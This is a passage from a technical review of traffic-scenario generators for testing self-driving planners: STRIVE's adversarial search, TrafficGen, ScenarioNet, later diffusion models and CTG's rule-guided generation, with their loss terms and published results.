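L_prior penalises latent vectors that are improbable given the past two seconds. The prior network models each of a vector's 32 numbers with a normal distribution, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the mean. Moving one number three standard deviations from its mean adds 4.5 to the penalty before weighting.

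A vehicle about to cause a crash is improbable almost by definition, since the training data contains no crashes. STRIVE therefore reduces the penalty for the likely adversary. It adds up δ for each vehicle over all time steps, subtracts the total from 1 to get γ, and computes the vehicle's weight as

w = γ · w_max + (1 − γ) · w_min

with w_min = 0.005 and w_max = 1. For the nearest of the three vehicles, γ is 0.048 and w is 0.052, so only about 5% of the full penalty for unlikely driving applies to it. Three standard deviations then add 0.24 instead of 4.5.

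L_init keeps each latent vector close to its starting value, which is known to be realistic because it came from a recording. It uses the same formula with a minimum of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.5.

| Distance from the ego vehicle | Softmin weight δ | Weight on L_prior | Weight on L_init |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.952 | 0.052 | 0.071 |
| 5 m | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.479 |
| 10 m | 0.0003 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

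The prior therefore restrains the surrounding traffic much more than the adversary, the vehicle whose behaviour most needs to be believable to a tester. Rempe and colleagues explain that a large prior penalty made collisions difficult to cause, although a variant without the discount or L_init still caused them in 30.5% of scenes.

The remaining terms penalise physical overlap. L_agent represents each vehicle as a row of five discs and penalises overlap between the discs of any two non-ego vehicles. L_env penalises vehicles that are partly outside the drivable area. It ignores vehicles that are completely outside, because they give no useful gradient. STRIVE computes these terms on trajectories with three times as many time steps, because two cars could otherwise pass through each other between steps. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 5 metres in the original half-second step.

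L_plan stops vehicles behind the ego vehicle from running into it. Rempe and colleagues added it after seeing several indirect attacks, in which a car in front braked suddenly, the planner braked too, and a third vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind. STRIVE can find such chains of events because every vehicle is free to move.

The team balanced all these weights by inspecting a small set of generated scenarios. The same values may not suit another dataset or planner, so a tester who changes either should expect to retune them.

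### Searching for an escape

In some successful attacks, the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision, for example when several cars squeeze it from all sides. STRIVE filters these out with a second optimisation, which holds the other vehicles to their adversarial trajectories and adjusts z_plan to make the ego vehicle avoid them.

The ego vehicle's new objective penalises improbable driving with a weight of 0.005, and hitting vehicles or leaving the road with a weight of 10 each. STRIVE keeps optimising the other vehicles' latent vectors to reproduce the adversarial movements, because a change to the ego vehicle alters the messages in the graph and so may alter the other vehicles' trajectories. It also extends the ego path from six seconds to eight, so that avoiding one collision doesn't leave the car about to hit something else.

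STRIVE counts a scenario as solvable if 200 iterations of the search produce a path without a collision, and discards it otherwise. The search has access to the adversary's entire future path, so a solution does not prove that a planner reacting in real time could have avoided the collision.

### Results against two planners

Rempe and colleagues attacked the replay planner and a rule-based planner that reacts to traffic. The rule-based planner uses a map of lane centre lines and predicts that other vehicles will follow their lanes. It generates candidate speeds along its own lane path and estimates the probability of a collision for each. It then picks the candidate that covers the most distance while staying below a set risk, or the least risky one if none is below the limit. It cannot change lanes. The team compares it to the planners of successful entrants in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge,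 a race for driverless cars.

The solvable column gives the share of collisions that the second optimisation found a way to avoid. Acceleration is the planner's, measured along its direction of travel.

| Planner | Scenes | Collisions | Solvable | Acceleration (m/s²) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | STRIVE | 43.7% | 82.4% | 0.85 | 7.82 |
| Rule-based | Unmodified | 1.2% | – | 1.63 | 8.48 |
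| Rule-based | STRIVE | 27.4% | 86.8% | 1.91 | 9.65 |

The rise from 1.2% to 27.4% is large enough to show clearly that the search works. The higher impact speed is much weaker evidence, because it is compared with the speed in only about six crashes (1.2% of 496 scenes).

These rates cover only scenes that passed the filter. Of the original 1,200 sequences, the rule-based planner crashed in about 136, or 11%, and about 118 of those crashes were solvable, so roughly one sequence in ten became a useful test. The replay planner had at most about 180 solvable crashes, since fewer than 500 sequences passed the filter.

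Searching a scene with ten vehicles takes 6 to 7 minutes with the rule-based planner, on a machine with one Titan RTX graphics card. At that rate, searching 496 scenes takes 50 to 58 hours, or almost half an hour for each useful scenario, not counting the search for an escape. This is slow but practical, because a tester can run it unattended over a weekend.

Head-on collisions are the most frequent type overall, probably because neither planner can swerve out of its lane. Rempe and colleagues already knew about this weakness, so they could use it to check that the search finds real faults. They later used the scenarios to tune the planner.

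Crowded scenes are only slightly harder, with a collision rate of 21.2% in scenes with at least 20 vehicles. The search concentrates on vehicles within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and rarely makes large changes to distant ones, as the softmin weights would suggest. However, the dataset provides little evidence about very dense traffic, because only 2 of the 496 scenes contained more than 50 vehicles.

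### Does the traffic model help?

To find out what the traffic model contributes, Rempe and colleagues built a version of the attack without it, which they called Bicycle. Its single adversary is the vehicle that STRIVE's filter identified as a likely candidate. Bicycle optimises this vehicle's acceleration profile through a bicycle model, much as Wang and colleagues did in AdvSim, with penalties for accelerating hard, leaving the road or hitting other vehicles.

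Bicycle has no stand-in for the planner, so to get gradients in closed loop it has to change each control slightly and rerun the planner. Because this took several hours per scenario, about 40 times as long as STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues compared the two only on the replay planner. They acknowledge that black-box search, which AdvSim uses, would have been more efficient, so the factor of 40 does not apply to AdvSim itself.

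The table describes the adversary's driving up to impact in the 139 scenes where both methods caused a collision.

| Measure | Bicycle | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, including sideways (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Adversaries that touched non-drivable ground | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar path in the training data (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Improbability under STRIVE's prior (negative log-likelihood) | 962.9 | 323.4 |
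| Solvable collisions | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The acceleration figures are the most convincing evidence for the traffic model. Bicycle explicitly penalises acceleration and STRIVE does not, yet STRIVE's adversaries accelerated only half as much to reach the ego vehicle. The difference in improbability is much weaker evidence, because improbability is measured with the same prior that STRIVE uses during its search.

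The other differences are small in absolute numbers. Solutions existed for 116 of STRIVE's collisions and 102 of Bicycle's. The numbers of adversaries that drove off-road were 15 and 23, a difference that could be chance. The second optimisation, which tests solvability, may also slightly favour STRIVE because it runs inside STRIVE's traffic model, which first has to fit the Bicycle scenarios. The replay planner doesn't react, so these results don't show how STRIVE and Bicycle would compare against a planner that does.

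### What happened when others ran STRIVE

Later teams have used STRIVE as a baseline for their own generators, providing some independent evidence of how well it works. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model*, ran the official code on nuScenes against a rule-based planner. STRIVE caused collisions with the adversary in 22.7% of cases and took about 610 seconds per scenario. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, tested it against a lane-following planner modelled on STRIVE's own and measured a collision rate of 20.8% and a time of 466 seconds. Both rates are lower than the original 27.4%, but close enough to suggest that the result is reproducible, given that the scenes and simulation settings differed.

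The evidence on realism is less favourable. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, STRIVE's adversaries left the road in 18.9% of cases and AdvSim's in 15.6%, whereas STRIVE had done better than Bicycle. AdvSim also caused slightly more collisions (24.7%) and took a little over half as long as STRIVE. The benefit of a learned prior over direct control of the vehicle therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

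However, the main cause of the off-road driving may be the traffic model or the map rather than the attack. Peng and colleagues found that the other vehicles in STRIVE's scenarios left the road in 16.6% of cases, almost as often as the adversaries did. Li and colleagues found a clearer difference, with off-road rates of 11.2% for adversaries and 5.8% for the rest. Their adversaries also deviated from where the recorded drivers had gone by an average of 15.9 metres over the simulation.

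A different search can produce better attacks from the same type of traffic model. Peng and colleagues kept STRIVE's type of autoencoder but replaced the 200 gradient steps with a diffusion model that generates latent vectors. The collision rate rose to 38.2%, adversaries left the road less often, and the time fell to 172 seconds. However, the adversary hit a third vehicle in 5.7% of cases, compared with 0.9% for STRIVE. Li and colleagues reached a collision rate of 46.4% by requiring each generated trajectory to meet conditions on the point, angle and severity of the impact. They did not check which of their collisions were avoidable, so this figure is not directly comparable with a count of useful scenarios.

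In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured near misses instead of collisions. The team, most of whom worked at the autonomous-driving company Waabi, ran STRIVE's search on their own autoencoder, starting from real situations that had turned dangerous. The search produced near misses in 30.2% of cases, only about 7 percentage points more than the 22.9% the autoencoder produced without it. The search also made the distribution of accelerations less realistic, although the distribution of jerk became slightly more realistic.

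Gong and colleagues argue that scenarios from adversarial methods often look unnatural because real drivers aren't trying to hit anyone. They trained their own generator on about 500 recorded dangerous situations and a larger number of simulated ones, and it produced near misses in 45.8% of cases. Their objection is fair if the aim is to reproduce the dangers of real traffic. But STRIVE targets a particular planner, and a generator that doesn't use the planner can find its weaknesses only by chance.

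*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) argues that a loss based on minimising distance ignores the particular traffic situation, which leads to little variety, excessive aggression and driving off the map. L_adv indeed has no term for the angle or speed of an impact, or for why a driver might have made the manoeuvre. Only the prior and the initialisation penalty could supply such context, and STRIVE relaxes both for the adversary.

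### What STRIVE cannot search for

STRIVE assumes perfect perception, so it searches only for planning failures. NVIDIA has used it in DRIVE Sim, its 3D driving simulator, to create several different accidents at one intersection from a single recorded drive. DRIVE Sim renders the scenes, so developers can feed them to a perception system, but the search still chooses the trajectories without accounting for what the sensors would detect.

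The main experiments include only cars and trucks. As a trial, Rempe and colleagues trained the traffic model on every category in nuScenes and caused collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but only against the replay planner and with an adversary chosen in advance. The search changes only the last six seconds of each eight-second scenario, so it can't create a danger that develops slowly, such as a driver drifting between lanes for half a minute.

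The prior excludes some behaviour that is realistic but rare. For example, STRIVE has difficulty producing a parked car that pulls out into traffic, because parked cars in the training data seldom move. The search also sometimes produces unrealistic behaviour when no suitable vehicle is nearby, such as an adversary crossing non-drivable ground to reach the ego vehicle. A tester can detect and discard these off-road cases automatically, but can't recover hazards that the search failed to produce.

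Like the other searches that start from existing traffic, STRIVE can't add a vehicle to an empty lane or populate a map without recorded traffic. It does sometimes set a stationary vehicle in motion.

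## Filling a map with realistic traffic: TrafficGen

TrafficGen generates the traffic that STRIVE has to take from a recording. It can fill an empty road map with vehicles, add vehicles to a recorded scene, or extend a trajectory that ends early.

Most trajectories in the Waymo data are incomplete, so many vehicles appear or vanish partway through a replay. TrafficGen is designed to learn from these fragments and still generate complete trajectories. It splits the task between two networks. One places vehicles on the map at a single moment, and the other generates their trajectories from there.

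### Dividing the map into regions

TrafficGen represents the map and the traffic together, as a list of small regions. The dataset gives each lane's centre line as a series of points. TrafficGen joins each point to the next with a short vector and treats a square around the vector's midpoint, 5 metres on each side, as one region. The entry for a region contains:

- the two end points of the vector, the type of lane and the state of any traffic light that controls it;
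- whether a vehicle is in the region;
- if there is one, its position, heading, speed, length and width.

TrafficGen represents each vehicle's position and heading relative to its lane. In the cut-in described earlier, the car changing lanes has a relative heading of about 11 degrees whether the road runs north, runs east or follows a bend, so the network doesn't have to learn the manoeuvre separately for each direction.

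Whether a vehicle belongs in one region depends on the others, for example on whether a queue has formed ahead. The standard way to share this information is attention, in which the network compares every region with every other. A complex map has up to 1,000 regions, so attention would need about a million comparisons. TrafficGen uses an approximation that needs less computation, called multi-context gating, which summarises the whole scene in one context vector. The encoder has five blocks. Each block updates the features of every region using the context vector, then computes a new context vector by taking the largest value of each feature across all regions. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square.

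### Placing vehicles one at a time

Tan, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *SceneGen*, had already generated traffic by inserting road users into a map one by one. TrafficGen works in a similar way:

1. The encoder processes the map and any vehicles already on it.
2. A small network gives each region a weight, and TrafficGen draws a region at random according to these weights.
3. Further small networks turn the features of that region into probability distributions for the new vehicle's position, heading, speed and size. TrafficGen draws a value from each.
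4. TrafficGen adds the vehicle to the scene and returns to step 1, until it reaches the number of vehicles the user asked for.

Each distribution in step 3 is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions. For the position q, it has the form

p(q) = Σ πₖ · N(q; μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the probability of component k, and μₖ and Σₖ are its mean and covariance. TrafficGen uses ten components. Just before a traffic light, for instance, many cars stand still and others pass at 15 metres per second. A single normal distribution fitted to both groups would favour speeds around 7 or 8 metres per second, which few drivers choose there. A mixture can put one component near zero and another near 15.

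After choosing a region, TrafficGen draws a car's heading and speed separately, so it could give a car the heading of one that is turning and the speed of one going straight. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) object to this design in *SceneStreamer*, although Peng and Zhou also worked on TrafficGen. Their newer model generates the attributes in sequence, so the velocity can depend on the heading.

Unlike TrafficGen, SceneGen can't fill a gap in an existing scene, because it inserts road users in a fixed order, from left to right and top to bottom, and gives zero probability to any position that would break this order. It also produces only a snapshot, without movement. But SceneGen places pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles, and it learns when to stop adding them, while TrafficGen leaves the number of vehicles to the user.

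### Training by hiding vehicles

To train the placement network, Feng and colleagues took real snapshots, hid some of the vehicles at random and had the network restore them. The loss is

L = BCE(w, m) − log p(position) − log p(heading) − log p(speed) − log p(size)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy between the weights w and the true occupancy m of the regions. It grows when the network gives a low weight to a region that held a vehicle or a high weight to an empty one. The other terms grow when the network assigns low probability to the hidden vehicle's true attributes. Because the number of hidden vehicles varies, the network learns to continue from both nearly empty and nearly full scenes.

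The training set consisted of 50,000 Waymo scenarios, each with at least eight road users. Feng and colleagues cropped each scenario to a 120-metre square around the recording vehicle and took ten snapshots, two seconds apart. Incomplete trajectories are not a problem, because a vehicle visible for only three seconds still appears correctly in one or two snapshots.

### Long trajectories from short predictions

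The second network is a motion forecasting model. Such models normally take a vehicle's past movement as input, which causes two problems for TrafficGen. A newly placed vehicle has no past movement, and in a long simulation the model would have to use its own earlier output, which gradually drifts away from the recordings it was trained on. TrafficGen instead uses the encoder's context vector as input. This discards some information, because a snapshot gives a car's speed but not whether it is braking.

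For each vehicle, the network predicts several possible trajectories and a probability for each. TrafficGen samples one, moves the vehicle along only the first part of it, encodes the new scene and predicts again. In training, only the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one counts towards the loss, so the others can represent different manoeuvres, such as a turn where the recorded driver went straight on.

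TrafficGen trains this step on the path of the recording vehicle, which has no gaps, so it can generate complete trajectories even though most of those in its data are incomplete. However, every generated vehicle's driving is then modeled on the recording vehicle, which probably drives more cautiously than average traffic.

Feng and colleagues tested how often the network should make a new prediction by generating nine seconds of movement in each of 1,000 held-out scenarios. The distances in the table are measured from the recorded path, and the last column gives the average share of vehicles in a scenario that collided with another vehicle.

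| Time between predictions | Average distance | Final distance | Vehicles that collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 s | 1.55 m | 4.62 m | 7.5% |
| 3 s | 1.54 m | 4.59 m | 6.4% |
| 1 s | 1.56 m | 4.64 m | 4.9% |

When TrafficGen predicts only once every nine seconds, each vehicle's whole path is fixed at the start, so if a car changes lanes, the car behind can drive into it. Predicting every second lets the car behind respond and reduces the share of vehicles that collide by about a third. The distance errors hardly change, so they don't reflect this improvement.

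A collision rate of 4.9% is still high for nine seconds of ordinary driving, since it means that about one vehicle in a scene of 20 collides. The true rate of contact may be higher, because two vehicles count as colliding only if they overlap by more than a set amount.

### How much of the gain comes from the regions

To test the placement network, Feng and colleagues removed the vehicles from held-out scenarios, had the network place new ones, and compared these with the real ones. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The comparison with SceneGen is probably fair, because Shuhan Tan worked on both methods. They also built a version of SceneGen that takes TrafficGen's regions as input, and versions of TrafficGen that each lack one component.

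| Method | Position | Heading | Speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneGen | 0.1452 | 0.1387 | 0.1860 | 0.1286 |
| SceneGen with TrafficGen's regions | 0.1362 | 0.1307 | 0.1772 | 0.1190 |
| TrafficGen | 0.1192 | 0.1189 | 0.1602 | 0.0932 |
| TrafficGen without the regions | 0.1480 | 0.1888 | 0.2233 | 0.0945 |
| TrafficGen with existing vehicles hidden | 0.1420 | 0.1375 | 0.2329 | 0.0987 |
| TrafficGen with traffic lights hidden | 0.1318 | 0.1286 | 0.1835 | 0.1161 |

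TrafficGen's traffic is closer to real traffic than SceneGen's on all four attributes, by 18% for position and 14% for heading and speed. Giving SceneGen TrafficGen's map regions closes about a third of these gaps. Without the regions, TrafficGen does worse than the original SceneGen on every attribute except size. TrafficGen's map representation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the rest of its design.

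Hiding the existing vehicles worsens speed the most, which makes sense because drivers match their speed to the cars around them. Hiding traffic lights worsens vehicle sizes more than hiding the other vehicles does, which is harder to explain because traffic lights have no obvious connection to vehicle size. Feng and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

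The test also measures each attribute separately. Two overlapping cars could each have an ordinary position, heading and speed, so the table doesn't show whether TrafficGen's vehicles overlap when they first appear.

### What a search for failures gains from it

TrafficGen could give testers more starting points for STRIVE's search. STRIVE discarded 704 of its 1,200 recorded sequences because its filter found no plausible collision in them. A tester could use TrafficGen to add vehicles to these scenes and simulate two seconds of driving, to supply the past movement STRIVE needs before the search starts. Feng and colleagues didn't test this combination, and a tester would have to check that the generated scenes count as normal under STRIVE's traffic model.

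Users can also make traffic denser with TrafficGen by requesting more vehicles. Feng and colleagues did this to create harder scenarios for training a driving agent by reinforcement learning. But the network doesn't limit the number of vehicles to what the road can hold, so very dense scenes need checking.

Longer trajectories would give dangers more time to develop than STRIVE's eight seconds, but there is less evidence for them because the published measurements stop at nine seconds. The vehicles also all start within a 120-metre square. An ego vehicle that starts at the centre and travels at 15 metres per second reaches the edge in four seconds, and after that it meets only vehicles that have also driven out of the square.

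To make the traffic react, Feng and colleagues import it into MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. Each vehicle steers along its generated path, while the Intelligent Driver Model, one of the hand-written formulas mentioned earlier, sets its speed. The vehicles can brake for the ego vehicle but can't swerve around it. This suits ordinary traffic but works less well for replaying an adversarial trajectory, because the formula may slow the adversary just before the dangerous moment that a search was designed to create.

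### What TrafficGen leaves out

TrafficGen's networks are trained only to reproduce recorded traffic, and the sampling does not target failures, so the generated scenes should cause problems for a planner about as rarely as real traffic does. Even the simple rule-based planner in STRIVE's experiments seldom crashed in unmodified scenes. A tester who used only TrafficGen would have to generate many scenes and keep the few in which the planner failed.

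Feng and colleagues also removed some of the most dangerous vehicles from the data. They kept only vehicles within 5 metres of the nearest lane's centre line and heading within 90 degrees of the lane's direction. They see this as an advantage because it stops the network from placing vehicles off the road or facing the wrong way. Most such vehicles are probably errors in the data, but the filter can't distinguish them from real hazards. It excludes a driver going the wrong way on a motorway, a car waiting to pull out of a driveway more than 5 metres from the road, and probably a driver overtaking in the oncoming lane. The filter applies only to where vehicles start, so a generated vehicle could still leave the road later, but only by mistake.

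Nor does TrafficGen place pedestrians or cyclists, so a tester who needs them has to use another method, such as ScenGE.

### Comparing datasets with TrafficGen: ScenarioNet

A traffic model trained on one dataset may not suit the roads of another city. Until recently this was awkward to study because every dataset had its own file format. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) provides a common format and converters for Waymo, nuScenes, nuPlan, Lyft and Argoverse data. Each scenario becomes one file containing the map, every road user's trajectory, the traffic lights and some statistics. A tester can select scenarios by property, such as having more than 200 road users, and run them in the MetaDrive simulator.

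The team retrained TrafficGen on a mixture of Waymo scenarios, nuPlan scenarios from Boston and artificial scenarios that MetaDrive assembled from standard pieces of road. They then passed 1,000 scenarios from each source through the encoder and plotted the resulting features in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together. The artificial scenarios formed separate clusters, except for two intersections that appeared among the real ones. Waymo and nuPlan overlapped much more, but Waymo had complex junctions that the Boston data lacked.

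This suggests that a developer should retrain TrafficGen before using it in a city with different roads. The t-SNE plot doesn't show how badly the model would do without retraining, because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves the distances between them. The encoder also processes the map and the traffic together, so the clusters may reflect the shape of the roads more than how people drive on them. Li and colleagues show pictures of the traffic that the retrained model generated, but they don't report any measurements of its quality.

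### Placing all the vehicles at once

Once TrafficGen has placed a vehicle, it can't move that vehicle to make room for the next. Several newer generators use diffusion models, which begin with random positions for all the vehicles and adjust them together. *Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) uses one trained on Argoverse 2, another public dataset. A second diffusion model generates the trajectories, guided by simple candidate paths that follow the nearby lanes at various speeds and sideways offsets.

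These candidates help most on unfamiliar roads. On maps bent into shapes that the model had not seen, vehicles ended an average of 1.52 metres from the centre of their lane, compared with 1.90 metres without the candidates and 2.48 metres for a plain diffusion model. On the original maps, the plain model's vehicles left the road least often, but only because most of them hardly moved. Path Diffuser's trajectories last six seconds, shorter than TrafficGen's.

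Lee, Pant and Fischmeister (2026), in *Top-down Traffic Scenario Generation via Joint Initial-Goal Diffusion and Trajectory Infilling*, give each vehicle a destination as well. TrafficGen draws a new trajectory at every prediction, so nothing makes a car that was about to turn left still want to turn left a second later. The new model, TrafficDiffuser, generates the start and the end of every trajectory together and then fills in the path between them:

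path(h) = straight line(h) + h(1 − h) · f(h)

Here h runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and f is a correction that a neural network learns from the map and the other vehicles. The factor h(1 − h) is zero at both ends, so the path always reaches its destination. A tester can also see at once which vehicles will cross the ego vehicle's route. However, each pair of end points yields only one path, so the paths vary only if the end points do.

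The table shows the team's results for the initial placement. The team had to rebuild SceneControl, an earlier diffusion model, because its code is not public. The speed column shows the distance between the generated and real speed distributions.

| Source of the vehicles | Colliding | Off the road | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.50% | 1.70% | – |
| SceneControl | 4.40% | 5.25% | 0.160 |
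| Path Diffuser | 4.22% | 5.36% | 0.152 |
| TrafficDiffuser | 9.80% | 5.10% | 0.068 |

TrafficDiffuser's speeds are much more realistic, probably because the distance to the destination indicates how fast a vehicle must be going. But nearly one in ten of its vehicles overlaps another in the starting positions, about twenty times the rate in the real data. The advertised 2.8% reduction in off-road placements is a negligible drop from 5.25% to 5.10%. All three models ran without guidance, an extra step that pushes vehicles apart during generation and would probably reduce the overlaps. Neither diffusion paper includes TrafficGen in its tests, so it is unclear whether placing vehicles all at once produces fewer overlaps than placing them one at a time.

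### Letting vehicles enter and leave

SceneStreamer improves on TrafficGen most clearly in long simulations. TrafficGen fixes the set of vehicles at the start, so the streets around the ego vehicle empty as it drives away from its starting point. SceneStreamer can add vehicles at any time. At each step, it generates the state of the traffic lights, then any new road users, then an acceleration and a turning rate for every road user in the scene. One network handles both placement and movement, and the road users include pedestrians and cyclists.

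In *SceneDiffuser++*, Tan, Lambert and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Waymo, pursue the same aim for a whole trip. They wanted to simulate a drive from one address to another, including turns into streets that the original recording never reached. Their diffusion model gives every vehicle an extra value at each time step for whether it is visible. When the value rises, the vehicle enters the scene or emerges from behind an obstacle, and when it falls, the vehicle leaves or becomes hidden. During generation, the model multiplies the vehicle's other values by this one, so that the vehicle fades out instead of switching on and off between denoising steps.

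The model learned from 9.1-second clips, which contain many examples of vehicles coming and going, and then ran on maps extended by up to a kilometre. These longer simulations let testers study a planner that gets into difficulty after several minutes, for example by gradually falling behind on its route. They also make a search harder, because a small change early in a simulation can alter all the traffic that follows.

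TrafficGen and the successors discussed so far all need a map. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) generates the lanes as well. An autoencoder compresses lane centre lines and vehicles into latent vectors, and a diffusion model learns to generate new sets of these vectors, which decode into a road layout with traffic. This would let a developer test a planner at junctions that nobody has surveyed. The developer would have to check that such a junction could exist before acting on a failure there.

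## Steering generated traffic with rules: CTG and its adversarial successors

Unlike TrafficGen and STRIVE, CTG (controllable traffic generation) lets the user change how traffic behaves by writing a new rule, without retraining the model. Later teams used the same technique to steer other vehicles into the ego vehicle.

### Turning noise into driving

CTG's traffic model is a diffusion model. To train it, Zhong and colleagues took the accelerations and yaw rates of vehicles recorded in nuScenes and mixed them with increasing amounts of random noise. After k of 100 steps, the noisy controls are

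aᵏ = √ᾱₖ · a⁰ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

where a⁰ is the recorded controls, ε is random noise, and ᾱₖ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k rises to 100. A neural network learns to recover a⁰ from aᵏ. It also receives an image of the local map and the recent movements of the vehicle and its neighbours. The training loss is the squared error in the recovered controls and in the positions, speeds and headings that they produce.

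To generate a trajectory, CTG starts with pure noise in place of the controls and repeats four steps 100 times:

1. The unicycle model converts the current controls into a path.
2. The network receives the controls and the path, and predicts the clean controls.
3. From this prediction CTG computes μ, the average of the slightly less noisy controls that should come next, and shifts it towards obeying the rule.
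4. CTG adds a little random noise to μ, which gives the controls for the next round.

CTG always derives the path from the controls, so even a partly denoised trajectory follows the unicycle model. Starting from different noise gives a different trajectory.

The shift in step 3 is called guidance. The network is not trained on the rule, so the user can apply a new one at any time. CTG needs only a score for how well a trajectory obeys the rule and a gradient that shows how to improve that score. CTG calculates the score from a formula, whereas Diffuser, an earlier method for planning robot movements, learned it from data.

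### Writing a rule in signal temporal logic

Users write CTG's rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about values that change over time. They join comparisons, such as "the speed is below 10 metres per second", using logical words ("and", "or", "not", "implies") and words about time ("always", "eventually", "until"). One of CTG's rules for stop signs is roughly "always, if a vehicle is in the stop region, then eventually it stands still there for a set time".

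Every STL rule has a robustness, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The standard definition builds this number up from the parts of the rule:

- For "speed below 10", the robustness at one moment is 10 minus the speed.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, because a single violation breaks the rule.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over time, because a single success is enough.
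- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a car's speed at three successive time steps is 8, 9.5 and 11 metres per second, and the rule is "always below 10 metres per second". The margins are 2, 0.5 and −1, and the robustness of the whole trajectory is the smallest of these, −1. A small change to either of the first two speeds would not affect the robustness, so the gradient comes entirely from the last step.

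However, CTG adjusts accelerations, not speeds. With a time step of Δt, the last speed is

v₃ = v₀ + Δt · (a₀ + a₁ + a₂)

so all three accelerations affect it equally, and guidance reduces all of them. If the last speed drops by 1.2, the three speeds become 7.6, 8.7 and 9.8, and the robustness rises to 0.2. The car slows down early instead of braking sharply at the moment it would break the limit.

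For the rule "eventually within 2 metres of a point", a car that is 12, 6 and then 3 metres from the point has margins of −10, −4 and −1. The largest is −1, so the robustness is again −1 and the gradient again comes from the last step. Guidance therefore moves the car's final position towards the point, and the earlier distances have no effect.

The two values of −1 have different units, metres per second in one rule and metres in the other. If a user joins the rules with "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two numbers, so exceeding the limit by 1 metre per second counts the same as missing the point by 1 metre. A user who cares more about one rule would have to rescale it.

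### Applying the rule during generation

At each denoising step, CTG changes the average controls μ to

μ + α · ∇J(μ)

where J is the robustness and α sets the size of the change. It limits the change in each control to βₖ, which measures how much noise step k adds in training. This limit is loose at first, when the trajectory is mostly noise, and becomes tight towards the end. Guidance can therefore influence the whole manoeuvre but can't distort a nearly finished path very much.

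CTG guides several samples in this way and keeps the one that obeys the rule best. Zhong and colleagues call this filtration.

Some rules, such as "no collisions", involve more than one vehicle. The network denoises each vehicle's trajectory separately, so it can't coordinate vehicles on its own. For these rules, CTG denoises all the vehicles' trajectories at the same time, computes the robustness from all of them together, and passes the gradient back to each vehicle involved. If two cars would otherwise collide at a junction, the gradient adjusts both trajectories.

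The simulation runs in closed loop. Each vehicle follows the first half-second of its trajectory, and then CTG generates new trajectories from the updated positions. A 20-second simulation therefore requires 40 rounds of planning, each with 100 denoising steps.

### What obeying a rule costs

Zhong and colleagues tested CTG on 100 nuScenes scenes against the earlier traffic models SimNet, TrafficSim and BITS. They gave each model a way to optimise for the same rule as CTG. The speed limit in each scene was the speed that a quarter of the moving vehicles exceeded. Each vehicle's target speed was half its recorded speed, as in a traffic jam, and its goal waypoint was the place it reached after 15 seconds in the recording.

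Lower numbers are better in every column of the table. Each rule has its own violation score, so scores are comparable only within a row. Realism deviation is a statistical distance between generated and recorded vehicles in acceleration and jerk. The failure rate is the share of vehicles that collided or left the road. The last two columns show results for CTG, with guidance in every row except the first.

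| Rule | Violation, CTG without guidance or filtration | Violation, CTG | Violation, best rival | Realism deviation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.396 | 0.301 |
| Speed limit | 1.380 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.359 | 0.165 |
| Target speed | 2.662 | 0.150 | 0.610 | 0.855 | 0.179 |
| No collision | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.569 | 0.271 |
| No off-road driving | 0.369 | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.501 | 0.455 |
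| Goal waypoint | 7.052 | 1.943 | 1.533 | 0.564 | 0.387 |

CTG's traffic followed three of the five rules better than any rival's, and it was the closest to the recordings under all five. BITS with optimisation did better on collisions and waypoints, but its realism deviation was more than twice CTG's.

The target-speed rule raised the realism deviation the most, from 0.396 to 0.855. Much of this increase is unavoidable, because the measure compares the traffic with the original recordings and the rule requires it to differ from them. Cars at half their recorded speed also accelerate half as hard. A high deviation here doesn't necessarily mean the traffic would look strange.

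The off-road rule did worse, reducing violations by only about 8% while the failure rate rose from 30% to 46%, the highest of any method in that test. Since slightly fewer vehicles broke the rule, most of the extra failures were probably collisions. Guidance that moves a car away from the edge of the road can push it into the next lane, and this rule doesn't penalize hitting the cars there. A tester would do better to combine the two rules.

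Even without a rule, 30% of the vehicles collided or left the road within 20 seconds, so some crashes in adversarial tests would happen without an adversary.

Zhong and colleagues also tested two combinations of rules. When vehicles had to obey stop signs and stay on the road, the stop-sign violation fell from 2.573 to 0.528, compared with 0.849 for the best competing method. The second combination guided each vehicle to follow its recorded speed and pass through the point it had reached after 10 seconds in the recording. This resembles log replay, except that the vehicles can react if the ego vehicle does something new. The speed violation fell from 2.202 to 0.231 and the waypoint violation from 3.868 to 1.205, while the failure rate rose only slightly, to 33%.

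### Which parts of CTG matter

Further tests with the speed-limit rule show what each part of the method contributes.

| Version of CTG | Violation | Realism deviation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.019 | 0.359 | 0.165 |
| Guidance without filtration | 0.039 | 0.434 | 0.223 |
| Filtration without guidance | 1.327 | 0.387 | 0.294 |
| Neither | 1.380 | 0.396 | 0.301 |
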